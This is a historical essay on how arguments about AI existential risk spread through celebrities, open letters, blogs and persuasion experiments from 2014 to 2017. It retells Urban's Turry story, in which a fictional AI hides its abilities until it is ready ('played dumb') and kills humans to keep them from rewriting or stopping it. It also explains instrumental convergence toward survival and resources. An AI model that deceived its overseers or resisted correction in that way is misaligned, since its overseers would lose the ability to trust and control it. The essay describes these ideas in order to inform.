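These statements were not independent judgements. Musk was recommending a book by Bostrom, whom he had talked to before it came out, and Gates was agreeing with Musk. Hawking and Musk both advised CSER, the Cambridge centre. All three men drew largely on one small group of people, and none of them set out that group's argument in public. Musk's tweet may have been the most useful to a curious reader, because it named a book that explained it.

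### A mild letter

Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of CSER were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, which opened in 2014 to work on risks from powerful technology. In the institute's first year, Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the interesting question about AI was more "what we do about it" than what we think about it. The institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. To encourage frank discussion, the organisers invited no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

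The blog post *Stephen Hawking talking technology* reproduced a critic's article that called the meeting of roughly 70 researchers "genuinely secretive". The critic called Musk and Hawking "the collective voice of AI panic" and complained that their endlessly recycled quotes were a gold mine for harried reporters. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* listed the famous people at the conference and looked forward to another extraordinary year for "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

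On 11 January the institute published an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed. They wrote that AI was progressing steadily and its potential benefits were huge, so it was timely to study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The strongest sentence in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The text does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and the only bad outcomes it mentions are "potential pitfalls".

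This mildness is why people with such different views signed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in neural networks, who did not share their alarm. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, six years after chairing the panel that wanted to reassure the public.

Press coverage of the open letter on AI safety was more dramatic than the letter itself. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he described it as still decades away. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) reported that the two men had issued the letter, when they were only two of its many signatories. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was more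 accurate, describing a call for attention to safety and ethics "to prevent dangers to society", but it also put Hawking, Tallinn and Musk first. Musk's tweet to his 1.44 million followers was more accurate than all three articles, saying that leading AI developers had signed a letter "calling for AI safety research".

Reporters had a basis for linking the letter to superintelligence. The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which gave examples of useful work. In a sentence that Pueyo quotes, the document says few researchers would argue "with great confidence that the probability is negligible" that people will build systems that outdo them at most cognitive tasks. It also covers autonomous weapons, the subject of another open letter from the institute that summer.

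A letter this cautious probably wouldn't have made much news without Musk and Hawking. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets that covered it, from the BBC to Industry Week. The coverage was mostly about famous names.

### Ten million dollars, then a billion

Musk followed the letter with a gift of $10 million for research grants, which he announced on 15 January. The institute, then run by volunteers, would administer the grants. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that he wanted to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity". The effect of a famous person is easy to trace here, because the gift created a grant programme in a field that had relied on small donations.

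OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the January letter while at Google. Donors had pledged a billion dollars, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the next few years. They wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly.

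Ten months later a contributor to The Conversation described OpenAI's purpose as "to prevent an evil AI from bringing about the end of humanity". This omits the important fact that OpenAI meant to build advanced AI itself. Bostrom had feared a race between projects and wanted rivals to collaborate, but two of the best-known admirers of his book responded by starting another project. They would have said that an open non-profit was a better place for the technology than a single large company, and they may have believed it. Either way, the warnings did not convince their most famous supporters that people should build less AI.

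### Did Musk break the silence?

Yudkowsky later argued that Musk's tweet and demon remark broke the silence about AI in 2014, and that Hawking's careful essay had not. He thought Hawking sounded like he was trying hard to be sober, which suggested to people that they had to avoid a gaffe on this subject. In his account, Musk blurted out his view, and journalists got ready to report a gaffe but found that nobody would back them up, given Musk's reputation and the recent news about AI.

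Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI in 2014, also remembered the effect of Hawking's article as "negligible" and that of Musk's remarks as "huge", though he was less sure that Yudkowsky had the right reason. He also thought *Superintelligence* had been extremely important and counted its success as some evidence against Musk's approach.

Bensinger was well placed to see who wrote to MIRI, who gave it money and what people in technology talked about, but less so to see how the general public reacted. Some evidence from the time counts against him. In October 2014 the Daily Dot recalled that Hawking's essay had "made waves this spring" and started arguments about robots enslaving us. Pueyo's chronology also describes the article as attracting much attention. A story can attract attention for a fortnight without changing anything, so this does not refute Bensinger, but "negligible" is too strong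 where the press is concerned.

The comparison between Hawking and Musk is also confused, because Yudkowsky and Bensinger were talking about Hawking's April article. By December Hawking was as blunt as Musk, and his sentence about the end of the human race was widely repeated. Hawking's own two statements are a better test of whether bluntness matters, since the speaker is the same. The result favours Yudkowsky's theory of bluntness but undermines the idea that Hawking did not matter. The test is imperfect because Musk had already made AI a live topic for reporters by December.

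David Krueger, an AI researcher who joined the field in those years, remembered the sequence differently. He called the April article the first loud attempt to raise public awareness, and thought Russell's part in it should have been the turning point because nobody could dismiss a co-author of the main textbook as an outsider. But the young researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as part of the older, pre-machine-learning school of AI, and most of them did not want to hear about the subject. By 2016 they had become polite, and Krueger gave much of the credit to a technical paper and a workshop at a major conference.

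Krueger and Bensinger do not really contradict each other, because they were watching different audiences. A tweet from Musk could attract donors and headlines, but neither Musk nor Hawking could make a machine learning student take the problem seriously.

The best attempt to measure this is Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020). Their framework, the social amplification of risk, describes how people and institutions strengthen or weaken news of a danger as they pass it on, with side effects such as new rules or new organisations. They applied it to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when users began to associate AI significantly with risk. They found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. It came from experts' public statements. No disaster had occurred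 to set it off, as an accident might with nuclear power.

The April article and the August tweet both came before that quarter, so neither seems to have been enough alone. Musk's demon remark and Hawking's BBC interview both fall inside it, and the open letter, the donation and Gates's answer came within a month of its end. The study therefore supports the general claim that prominent people, rather than events, made existential risk the popular image of AI danger, but it does not separate Musk's influence from Hawking's. Neri and Cozman noted that reconstructing how the idea spread would take a network analysis, which they had not done. Twitter users, especially those who tweet about AI, are also a poor sample of the public.

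Musk, a rocket entrepreneur, and Hawking, a cosmologist, were also experts only in a loose sense. In a later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Neri describes public views of AI as shaped jointly by public figures such as Hawking and Musk and by comics, television and films. This seems more plausible than either influence alone. Audiences had known stories about dangerous robots for decades, but in late 2014 people with serious reputations began telling them to worry about the danger.

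The disadvantage of fame was that the argument came to depend on the reputation of whoever was making it. Musk's statements grew louder in 2017 and 2018. In June 2018, The New York Times published *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, which included a section headed "The Imperfect Messenger".

### Who gained from the warnings?

Some critics thought the warnings served the people who gave them. A writer in The Conversation argued in October 2016 that talk of doom "feeds egos" by casting business leaders as the few who will decide humanity's fate. He added that researchers who announce an existential threat attract generous funding and a chance to mix with the technology elite. Pueyo records another suspicion, that Musk's $10 million donation was a "pre-emptive strike" against bad public opinion that could have hindered profitable AI.

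Some of the famous people who warned about AI had interests in the field. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* shows that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all advisers to the centre. Their article named CSER and Tegmark's own institute among four institutes doing serious work. The International Business Times, reporting Musk's August tweet, noted that he had invested in Vicarious, a start-up working towards human-level AI.

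But these facts fit an innocent explanation just as well. People who worry about a danger can be expected to join the institutes that study it. The warnings are hard to explain as a pre-emptive strike, because talk of summoning a demon would be an odd way to calm the public, and asking for regulation of an industry is not an obvious way to profit from an investment in it. The suspicion of self-interest is more plausible for OpenAI, because someone who believes that AI could decide the future has a reason to want some control over it, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that reason was public-spirited.

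The wider charge was that corporations invented the fear of extinction. Krueger replied, correctly, that the work on it is older than the corporations. Yudkowsky's institute opened in 2000, ten years before DeepMind, and Good had no commercial interest in the idea in 1965. Motives don't affect whether the five steps are sound, but they matter to anyone who has not examined the steps and is relying on Musk's or Gates's word. That must have described most of the audience in 2015.

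The Conversation's writer also told readers to worry about "real challenges, such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction", as though worrying about AI would leave them less concerned about other problems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar idea in experiments that the University of Zurich reported in 2025. People who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as aware of its present harms. But these experiments came a decade after the BBC interview, when AI was already part of ordinary life. Readers in 2014 had far fewer examples of present harms to weigh against warnings of catastrophe.

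## How did blogs carry the argument, and did their readers change their minds?

Tim Urban published what may be the most widely read account of the whole argument on Wait But Why, the blog he had founded with Andrew Finn in 2013. He wrote long, joking explanations, with stick-figure drawings, of subjects such as procrastination and the apparent absence of alien civilisations. He posted the first half of *The AI Revolution* (2015) on 22 January, eleven days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and people had shared it about 22,000 times on social media by the time the second half came out a few days later. In May 2015, Muehlhauser judged that the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to superintelligence since Kurzweil's book ten years earlier. A year after publication, their reported readership was 2.5 million. That figure presumably counts visits, and nobody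 knows how many visitors finished the two very long posts.

Urban began by suggesting that the shock of cars, phones and the space station might kill somebody brought from 1750 to 2015. Somebody brought from 1500 to 1750 would be surprised but would survive. A fatal shock in 1750 would require a visitor from about 12,000 BC, and a fatal shock in 12,000 BC would require one from more than 100,000 years earlier. Urban called the necessary gap a "Die Progress Unit", observed that it kept shrinking, and said the next one might take only a couple of decades.

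The joke rests on Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that more advanced societies advance faster. Urban used it to weaken the reader's instinct that the future will look much like the present. The joke works well as teaching but less well as evidence, since nobody can measure how much progress would be fatal. Muehlhauser noted that the acceleration is heavily disputed and may be real for computers but not for energy or transport. He added, fairly, that most of Urban's later argument does not depend on it.

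Urban then sorted AI into three levels: narrow, general and super. Narrow AI includes spam filters, map apps and chess programs, while general AI would be as capable as a person across the board. Most of his readers knew AI either from films or from their phones, and the three levels let him present both as stages of one development while keeping them distinct. He also estimated when computers would match the brain's raw power, using Kurzweil's figure of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2015 a thousand dollars bought about 10¹³, a thousandth of that, up from a millionth in 2005 and a billionth in 1995. At that rate, an affordable computer would match the brain's raw power by 2025. Urban made clear that nobody knew how to make such a computer intelligent.

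### Turry

In the second half of his 2015 post on Wait But Why, Urban explained the danger with a story. Robotica, a start-up with 15 employees, has built a robot arm called Turry that writes "We love our customers" on cards in convincing handwriting. Turry photographs each card, compares it with thousands of samples and gets a rating of good or bad. Its only goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. One day Turry asks for more examples of casual English. Because competitors are close behind, the engineers break an industry rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, all humans die within a day. Turry's microscopic machines then turn the Earth into solar panels, paper and pens, and Turry sends out probes to write notes on other planets.

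Urban explained these events only afterward, using orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Turry's goal is still to write notes, however intelligent it becomes. It kills people because they could destroy it or rewrite its code, and because their bodies are a convenient source of atoms. It doesn't hate them, just as we don't hate our hair when we cut it. It also "played dumb" until it was ready, which is Bostrom's treacherous turn.

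So Urban's readers, unlike Hawking's, got all five steps of the argument. Turry is also more plausible than the paperclip maximiser in one respect. It is easy to see why a small company would give a handwriting robot a crude goal and plan to refine it later, whereas people often object that nobody would build a machine that cared only about paperclips. The weakest part of the story is Turry's progress from handwriting to nanotechnology, which happens offstage during a month in which the engineers notice nothing.

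Urban also gave immortality about as much room as extinction. He spent thousands of words on Kurzweil's hopes for reversing ageing. At the end he admitted, as most people who warned about AI did not, that he swung between wanting everyone to be incredibly cautious and worrying that somebody would cure death just after he died. In his reading list, he called *Superintelligence* the most rigorous look at the dangers and Barrat's *Our Final Invention* the best overall overview, which brought Barrat some of the renewed attention that newspapers had not given him.

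Urban told Y Combinator (2018) that he had read three books and probably 200 articles over about two weeks and "didn't talk to a soul." He generally aimed to get from two or three to about six on a ten-point scale of expertise, then make the same journey quicker and more fun for the reader. This describes good popular writing, but it also explains the kind of mistakes he made. Someone who reads 200 articles learns the main opinions, but not always which confident claims an expert would dismiss.

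### What Muehlhauser corrected

Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, generally agreed with the posts and was especially grateful that Urban had told readers that nobody serious was warning about evil robots. But he went through both almost line by line, and several of his corrections are important.

Muehlhauser's plainest correction concerned brain emulation. Urban had written that scientists had recently emulated the brain of a one-millimetre flatworm with 302 neurons, and that an ant and then a mouse might follow. "No we haven't", Muehlhauser replied. The animal is also a roundworm, not a flatworm. The error somewhat weakened Urban's argument, because he was extrapolating from this supposed success. Muehlhauser supplied a newer estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about 28 doublings from the worm's 302. At one doubling every two years, the usual pace for computing power, that would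 take 56 years, and nobody had yet emulated the worm. Muehlhauser also thought that computing power was the wrong thing to watch, because scanning brains in enough detail and understanding the results would take longer.

Urban seems to have accepted the correction. Gizmodo Australia, which republished the first half with permission, has the garbled phrase "we've not yet just recently been able to emulate", probably because the site lost the strikethrough on words Urban had crossed out. The claim that we have conquered the tiny worm brain still appears two sentences later.

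Urban had also written that most current models for reaching human-level AI involve a machine that improves itself. "They do? Says who?" Muehlhauser asked. He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before human level, and self-improvement to take over after that. In that case, people would have years to examine increasingly capable systems before the dangerous moment, whereas if machines improved themselves all the way to human level, that moment could come from a small laboratory with a lucky program, as it does in Urban's Robotica story. Muehlhauser added that almost nobody was working directly on recursive self-improvement, because it was too far beyond what anyone could do. That remark is now out of date, since the large AI companies openly use their own models to help build the next ones, but his broader point about engineers has held up better.

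In Urban's most dramatic passage, a computer reaches a four-year-old's understanding of the world, unifies the two great theories of physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human. Urban presented this only as something that could happen. Muehlhauser objected that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow to a mind that fast. He also pointed out that only a minority believed in a very quick takeoff, which the second half of Urban's own post supports. In the survey behind Urban's date of 2040 for human-level AI, the median expert gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of reaching human-level AI. Urban himself guessed that the middle estimate was 20 years.

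The figure of 170,000 has no unit either, and neither does the IQ of 12,952 that Urban mentions soon afterwards. IQ scores rank people against other people, so a score like that measures nothing. Urban was being playful, but numbers with this many digits look calculated. People who only encountered the series second-hand were likely to see this part of it. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, recommended the series on a popular blog by quoting its description of a machine that leaps from village idiot to Einstein and beyond.

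Urban said that Kurzweil had a pretty good record of predictions and linked to an article that put his accuracy at 86%, but Kurzweil had graded those predictions himself. Muehlhauser reported that independent graders gave him a much lower score. He still thought the record "actually pretty impressive", partly because no other futurist had written down so many specific forecasts over decades, though this also means there is no similar record to compare it with. Muehlhauser was more critical of Kurzweil's expectation of advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s, which he suspected almost no nanotechnologist shared. With three years of the decade left, his doubts look justified.

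Muehlhauser's most philosophical correction concerned the word "Friendly". Urban wrote that Turry "started off as Friendly AI" and then turned Unfriendly, because he had defined a friendly AI as one with a positive effect on humanity. Muehlhauser explained that in the usual meaning, a Friendly AI does not turn Unfriendly, and an AI that later does harm was Unfriendly all along and only lacked the power. Engineers could establish that Turry was friendly in Urban's sense by watching it write notes, but watching a weak Turry tells them very little about whether it is Friendly in the usual sense, which was Bostrom's reason for distrusting tests. Urban more or less corrected this later in the same post, when he wrote that Turry had just kept doing its thing as it became more advanced. By then MIRI was already dropping the term "Friendly", which made people think of C-3PO, and had begun to write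 about "alignment".

Muehlhauser also disputed Urban's claim that an AI is motivated by whatever goal its makers programmed. Most AI programs of 2015 had no goal in that sense. Siri, as far as he could tell from outside Apple, followed a long list of rules for responding to different requests. A Predator drone was closer to Urban's description. Its operator names a destination and the drone works out the route, because nobody can list every combination of take-off point, destination and wind. Muehlhauser expected goals to matter more as systems became more autonomous. In 2015, then, instrumental convergence was mainly about machines that did not exist yet.

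Most of these corrections make the story slower and less certain, but not all make it milder. Muehlhauser said that many of the people Urban had placed on "Anxious Avenue" were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, a much more pessimistic view than Urban's label suggests. He also doubted that developers could add safety at the end, which he compared to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable when nobody had designed it with that in mind. In October 2017 he added a note that this view was contentious, and that some people who had thought about the problem for longer were more optimistic. The post ends with a job advertisement for MIRI, so he was not neutral, although recruiting gave him little reason to slow down Urban's timetable.

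His forecasts can now be checked too. He said computers would soon beat people at Go, and AlphaGo did so ten months later. He also said that billions of dollars had not produced a translation program as good as a mid-level human translator, and that this would stay true for at least another ten years, until May 2025. It did for much of that time, but large language models now translate between major languages about as well as a competent professional. His correction of Urban is therefore out of date, and Urban's remark that translation is easy for a computer is closer to the truth than it was in 2015.

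### The blog for people who argue back

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex had a different readership, people who enjoyed finding flaws in arguments. Alexander had come from LessWrong and wrote long essays on medicine, politics and statistics. He had been interested in AI risk since about 2007. His May 2015 post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* described how the standard dismissal had changed after Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, from the claim that only internet crackpots believed in the danger to the claim that no real expert did. Alexander answered with a list of AI researchers who took the risk seriously, restricted to well-cited full professors and respected industry scientists.

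A list like this can refute the claim that no real experts agree, but it can't show what share of experts do. It was still useful to people trying to make the subject respectable. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended it on the Future of Life Institute's website within days, to counter the media's fixation on Musk, Hawking and Gates.

Alexander's main introduction to the subject was his *Superintelligence FAQ*, published in September 2016. He wrote it for readers who already had objections, whereas Urban tried to astonish his readers first. After explaining what a superintelligence is, Alexander asked whether this all sounded a lot like science fiction. He replied that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $400 million two years earlier and had agreed, as a condition, to set up an ethics board. He then went through the remedies that occur to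 most people, such as switching the machine off or giving it a few simple rules, and explained why a capable system might defeat each one. He later included the FAQ in *Futurism and Forecasting*, a collection on LessWrong, with posts such as *Should AI Be Open?* and a review of Hanson's book on emulated minds. He stayed with the subject for years, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later interviewed him about *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how superintelligence might arrive.

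LessWrong mainly provided ideas and corrections to writers who reached the public, rather than reaching the public itself. Urban quoted Yudkowsky's claim that there are no hard problems, only problems that are hard for a certain level of intelligence. He also thought the best attempt at a safe goal was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what we would want if we knew more and were more the people we wished to be. When the first half of Urban's series came out, a LessWrong post, *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence*, recommended it as "appropriately urgent without signaling paranoia or fringe-ness". One commenter there said none of the core ideas were new to him but thought he now understood them better. Another noticed that Urban had misdescribed the 2040 date, and Urban quickly changed the wording.

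### An experiment with a placebo

In September 2016, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* tested whether persuasive essays like those Alexander, Urban and others were writing changed readers' minds. Alexander invited his readers to read one essay and answer some questions, and said he particularly wanted people who thought AI risk was stupid. Readers with surnames from A to M took one version and the rest took another. About half the participants rated their views both before and after reading. The other half rated them only afterwards, because Alexander worried that people would remember their first answer and adjust it to please him.

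Alexander assigned each person one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI: Urban's *The Road to Superintelligence*, a draft of Alexander's FAQ, Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, and Michael Cohen's essay on extinction risk. The fifth was a placebo, the physicist Sean Carroll's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, which has nothing to do with AI risk. Alexander removed the authors' names and hosted all five on his site. Only about 10% of readers were pretty sure who had written their essay, and 70% said they had finished it.

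Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* followed in October. Alexander had decided beforehand that his main measure would be readers' answers, from 1 to 10, to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" Concern rose by half a point on average, and all five groups finished with means between 5 and 6. Readers of the AI essays finished significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another. Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument on the same scale.

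| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Alexander concluded that his readers most doubted the claims about timing, that human-level AI would arrive this century and that takeoff would be very fast. This encouraged him because the argument needs neither claim. But some readers accepted the argument's steps without being very concerned. One reader who looked through the data found four people who gave a 10 to human-level AI, hostility and defeat but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another suggested that such people might trust that somebody clever was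 working on the problem.

About two-thirds of the gain remained after a month. That is the experiment's most impressive result, since a polite answer given five minutes after reading would probably not last for weeks. But a reader counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and only 2,347 to the second. If people who found the subject tiresome were more likely to drop out, their absence explains some of the lasting gain.

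The participants were also an unusual group, volunteers from one blog. About 60% already had at least a fairly good knowledge of AI risk, and only about 2% had never heard of it. The 38% with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, but Alexander did not think this was clearly different from the overall increase of 0.5. Another commenter suspected that people were being nice, and wondered if the result would hold for an experimenter "less beloved than you". The placebo, an essay about simulation, was meant to control for this, but it does so only if its readers felt as much pull to be agreeable as people who had just read a plea about AI. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had not realised they were in the placebo group, and kept asking what their essay had to do with the subject.

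The result is harder to interpret because Alexander may have used only half of Urban's essay. *The Road to Superintelligence* is the title of the first half, which covers exponential progress and the intelligence explosion and ends at the question of whether a superintelligence would be benevolent. The Turry story, orthogonality and instrumental goals are in the second half. If Alexander used only the first, one group read two steps of the argument and gained about as much concern as the groups that read all of it. Alexander noticed that essays with different emphases had not changed different answers, and guessed that general worry had raised every rating. That seems right, and it suggests that spending an hour taking the subject seriously may matter more than any particular step. However, the groups' results were noisy enough to hide real differences.

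Readers' comments show where the essays failed to persuade some of them. One reader found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine that wants only paperclips superintelligent. Another gave up on Cantor's essay when he assumed she would have this reaction, because she had grown up on science fiction and felt patronised. Cantor, who joined the discussion, considered orthogonality, the idea that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, the main obstacle to persuading people. A third reader could not see how a program for running factories would come to study psychology or hacking, and Turry's story has the same gap.

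### A lecture in 2026

Ten years later, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a similar question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Both had a stake in the answer. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the floor.

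Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 filled in both surveys. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

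People who said they knew less about the subject beforehand raised their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, and the average gain was 12 points. Those who already knew a great deal gained three points on average. None of the ten self-described experts went up and two went down, which is too few to mean much. All the groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may well have decided that they hadn't known much before.

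The Harvard study is weaker evidence that arguments persuade than Alexander's experiment. It had no placebo talk and no follow-up, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper. People who choose to attend an event with that title are not a typical audience either. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. The two studies did find effects of similar size. The gain in Alexander's experiment was half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 6% of the scale, and the gain at Harvard was also about 6%, although Alexander asked about concern and the Harvard study asked about probability.

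Nobody ran a test like this on Urban's readers, who probably included far more newcomers than Alexander's. If newcomers shift more, the effect on Urban's readers may have been larger than half a point. But they had also chosen to read the posts, and many probably enjoyed the drawings and then forgot about them.

An average can also miss the changes that matter most. Some of Alexander's participants raised their concern by three points or more, and one person who reorganises a career around a blog post may matter more than a thousand who move half a point. Urban told Y Combinator that, after a talk at a place like MIT, two students credited his posts with their choice of career. One was going to work at SpaceX and the other in AI. Urban was delighted when he added up the working lives ahead of them, but he did not say whether the second student would work on AI safety.

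## Which claims travelled intact, and which were distorted?

Most popular versions were less complete than Urban's, giving only the conclusion and one or two of the five steps. Comparing them with carefully worded versions shows what happened to the other steps. Bostrom's short conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) had covered most of the argument eleven years before his bestseller. Stuart Russell put step 4 more neatly, in a sentence that Muehlhauser quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in late 2014. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page that was online by October 2017, gives the plainest version of the proponents' request and includes a list of myths.

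| Claim | Careful wording | Whose | What popular versions did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is possible | It "might turn out to take much longer" than a few decades | Bostrom | Kept the claim, often with a date attached |
| 2. It could soon far surpass us | The change "may be very rapid, perhaps a matter of days rather than years" | Bostrom | Kept the speed, sometimes without the "may" |
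| 3. Capability does not bring good goals | A machine's only goal could be "something completely arbitrary" | Bostrom | Simplified it, mostly inside the paperclip story |
| 4. Most goals give reasons to survive and gain resources | "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task" | Russell | Dropped it, or replaced it with a lust for power |
| 5. Slightly wrong goals could be fatal | A "big mistake in designing its goal system" could destroy the Earth | Bostrom | Kept the disaster, often with malice in place of the mistake |
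| What to do | Speed up safety research rather than slow down AI | Future of Life Institute | Mostly kept it |

A handful of texts can show how a claim changed, though only counts of newspaper articles can show how often.

### Soon, and certainly

One of the two mistakes Muehlhauser identified was thinking that the argument assumes human-level AI is coming soon, or that AI improves "exponentially". He and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. They wanted research to start early because they thought it would take decades.

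In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni still treated Bostrom's argument as a prediction that superintelligence was imminent, and argued against it mainly by asking experts when superintelligence would arrive. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, that Bostrom had never called it imminent. Russell had answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had taken that answer as a sign that Russell saw no threat.

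Newspapers were only partly to blame for distorted timelines. The Future of Life Institute complained that somebody who knew Bill Gates only from a British tabloid might think he expected superintelligence at any moment, when he had spoken of a few decades. But Musk himself had written of five years, or ten at most, and Urban had given his readers a date of 2040. Even people correcting others left out the uncertainty. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, a reply to an article by Michael Shermer, Torres (2017) told readers that surveys suggest we will "almost certainly" have human-level AI by the end of the century. The first myth on the institute's list is that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century.

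Popular accounts preserved the hedge about speed a little better. Hawking dropped it when he told the BBC what full AI would do, where Bostrom had written "may", but Urban presented his 90-minute leap only as a possibility. Torres described a self-improving program with exponential results but said that "no one really knows" how probable it is.

### Evil in place of competence

The other mistake Muehlhauser identified was thinking that AI would suddenly "wake up" and want to wipe us out. He expected any extinction to be a side effect of a machine using every available resource for its goal, whether that was making paperclips, winning an election or detecting terrorists. The Future of Life Institute wrote, "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." People don't generally hate ants, but they would destroy an anthill if it was in the way of a hydroelectric dam they wanted to build.

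The point that a dangerous AI need not be malevolent or conscious seems to have been distorted most. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) listed answers to named critics and labelled each by the subject of the disagreement. The list grew to 19 replies and a parody. Nine of the 19 are labelled "malevolence confusion" or "consciousness confusion", one with a question mark, and seven are labelled "timelines". The list is not a random sample, and the labels come from one side of the argument. Searle, for example, disagreed with Bostrom on principle, so "confusion" is unfair to him. But the critics were mostly scientists and philosophers, including Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Nearly half the replies to them dealt with evil or conscious machines, so ordinary newspaper readers probably also thought the argument was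 about such machines.

Pinker's case is the oddest, because his objection to the pessimists was very nearly the orthogonality thesis. In a 2015 passage that Torres quotes, he accused them of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and objected that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom used this idea to show that a brilliant machine might want something terrible, while Pinker used it to show that such a machine need not want power. Both can be right. They diverge at step 4, because a machine that doesn't want power may still need it to complete its task, and step 3 sounds reassuring if that is left out.

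Leaving out instrumental convergence therefore did more damage than leaving out any date. Popular accounts that mentioned self-preservation usually explained it differently. The fact-checking site Snopes described Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, as a network that became self-aware and set out to destroy humanity "in the interests of self-preservation". In the film, the will to survive comes with self-awareness, whereas the machine in Russell's sentence needs only a task to finish.

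### From a conference paper to two million players

Nobody is sure who first thought of the paperclips, though the idea probably came from the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky has said that it sounds like something he would say, but also like something Bostrom would say. Bostrom used it twice in the 2003 paper. The first time, it illustrated how different a machine's motives could be from ours, since a machine might care only about making paperclips and would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that. The second time, the paperclip goal resulted from a mistake by well-meaning programmers. Nobody asks for paperclips in either passage. Bostrom himself changed this in *Superintelligence*, where somebody has given an AI that manages a factory's production the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

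Popular writers mostly followed the later version. The Economist told the story in 2016, and Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* reposted it. In that article, the AI "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible", which makes the goal sound like a choice, but the writer kept the point about non-human motives. In October 2017, The Verge's *A game about AI making paperclips is the most addictive you'll play* asked, "what if we asked a super-intelligent AI to make paperclips?" It answered that this depends on how well we have trained the AI, since one with common sense might ask how many we wanted.

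The difference matters because it changes the remedy. If the problem is a careless order, people can give better orders or build a machine sensible enough to check. But Bostrom's machine could understand that we were appalled and carry on. Yudkowsky's version is even further from the careless order. The designers begin with a reasonable goal but lose control of what the system pursues as it improves, and it ends up valuing tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Better instructions would not prevent that loss of control.

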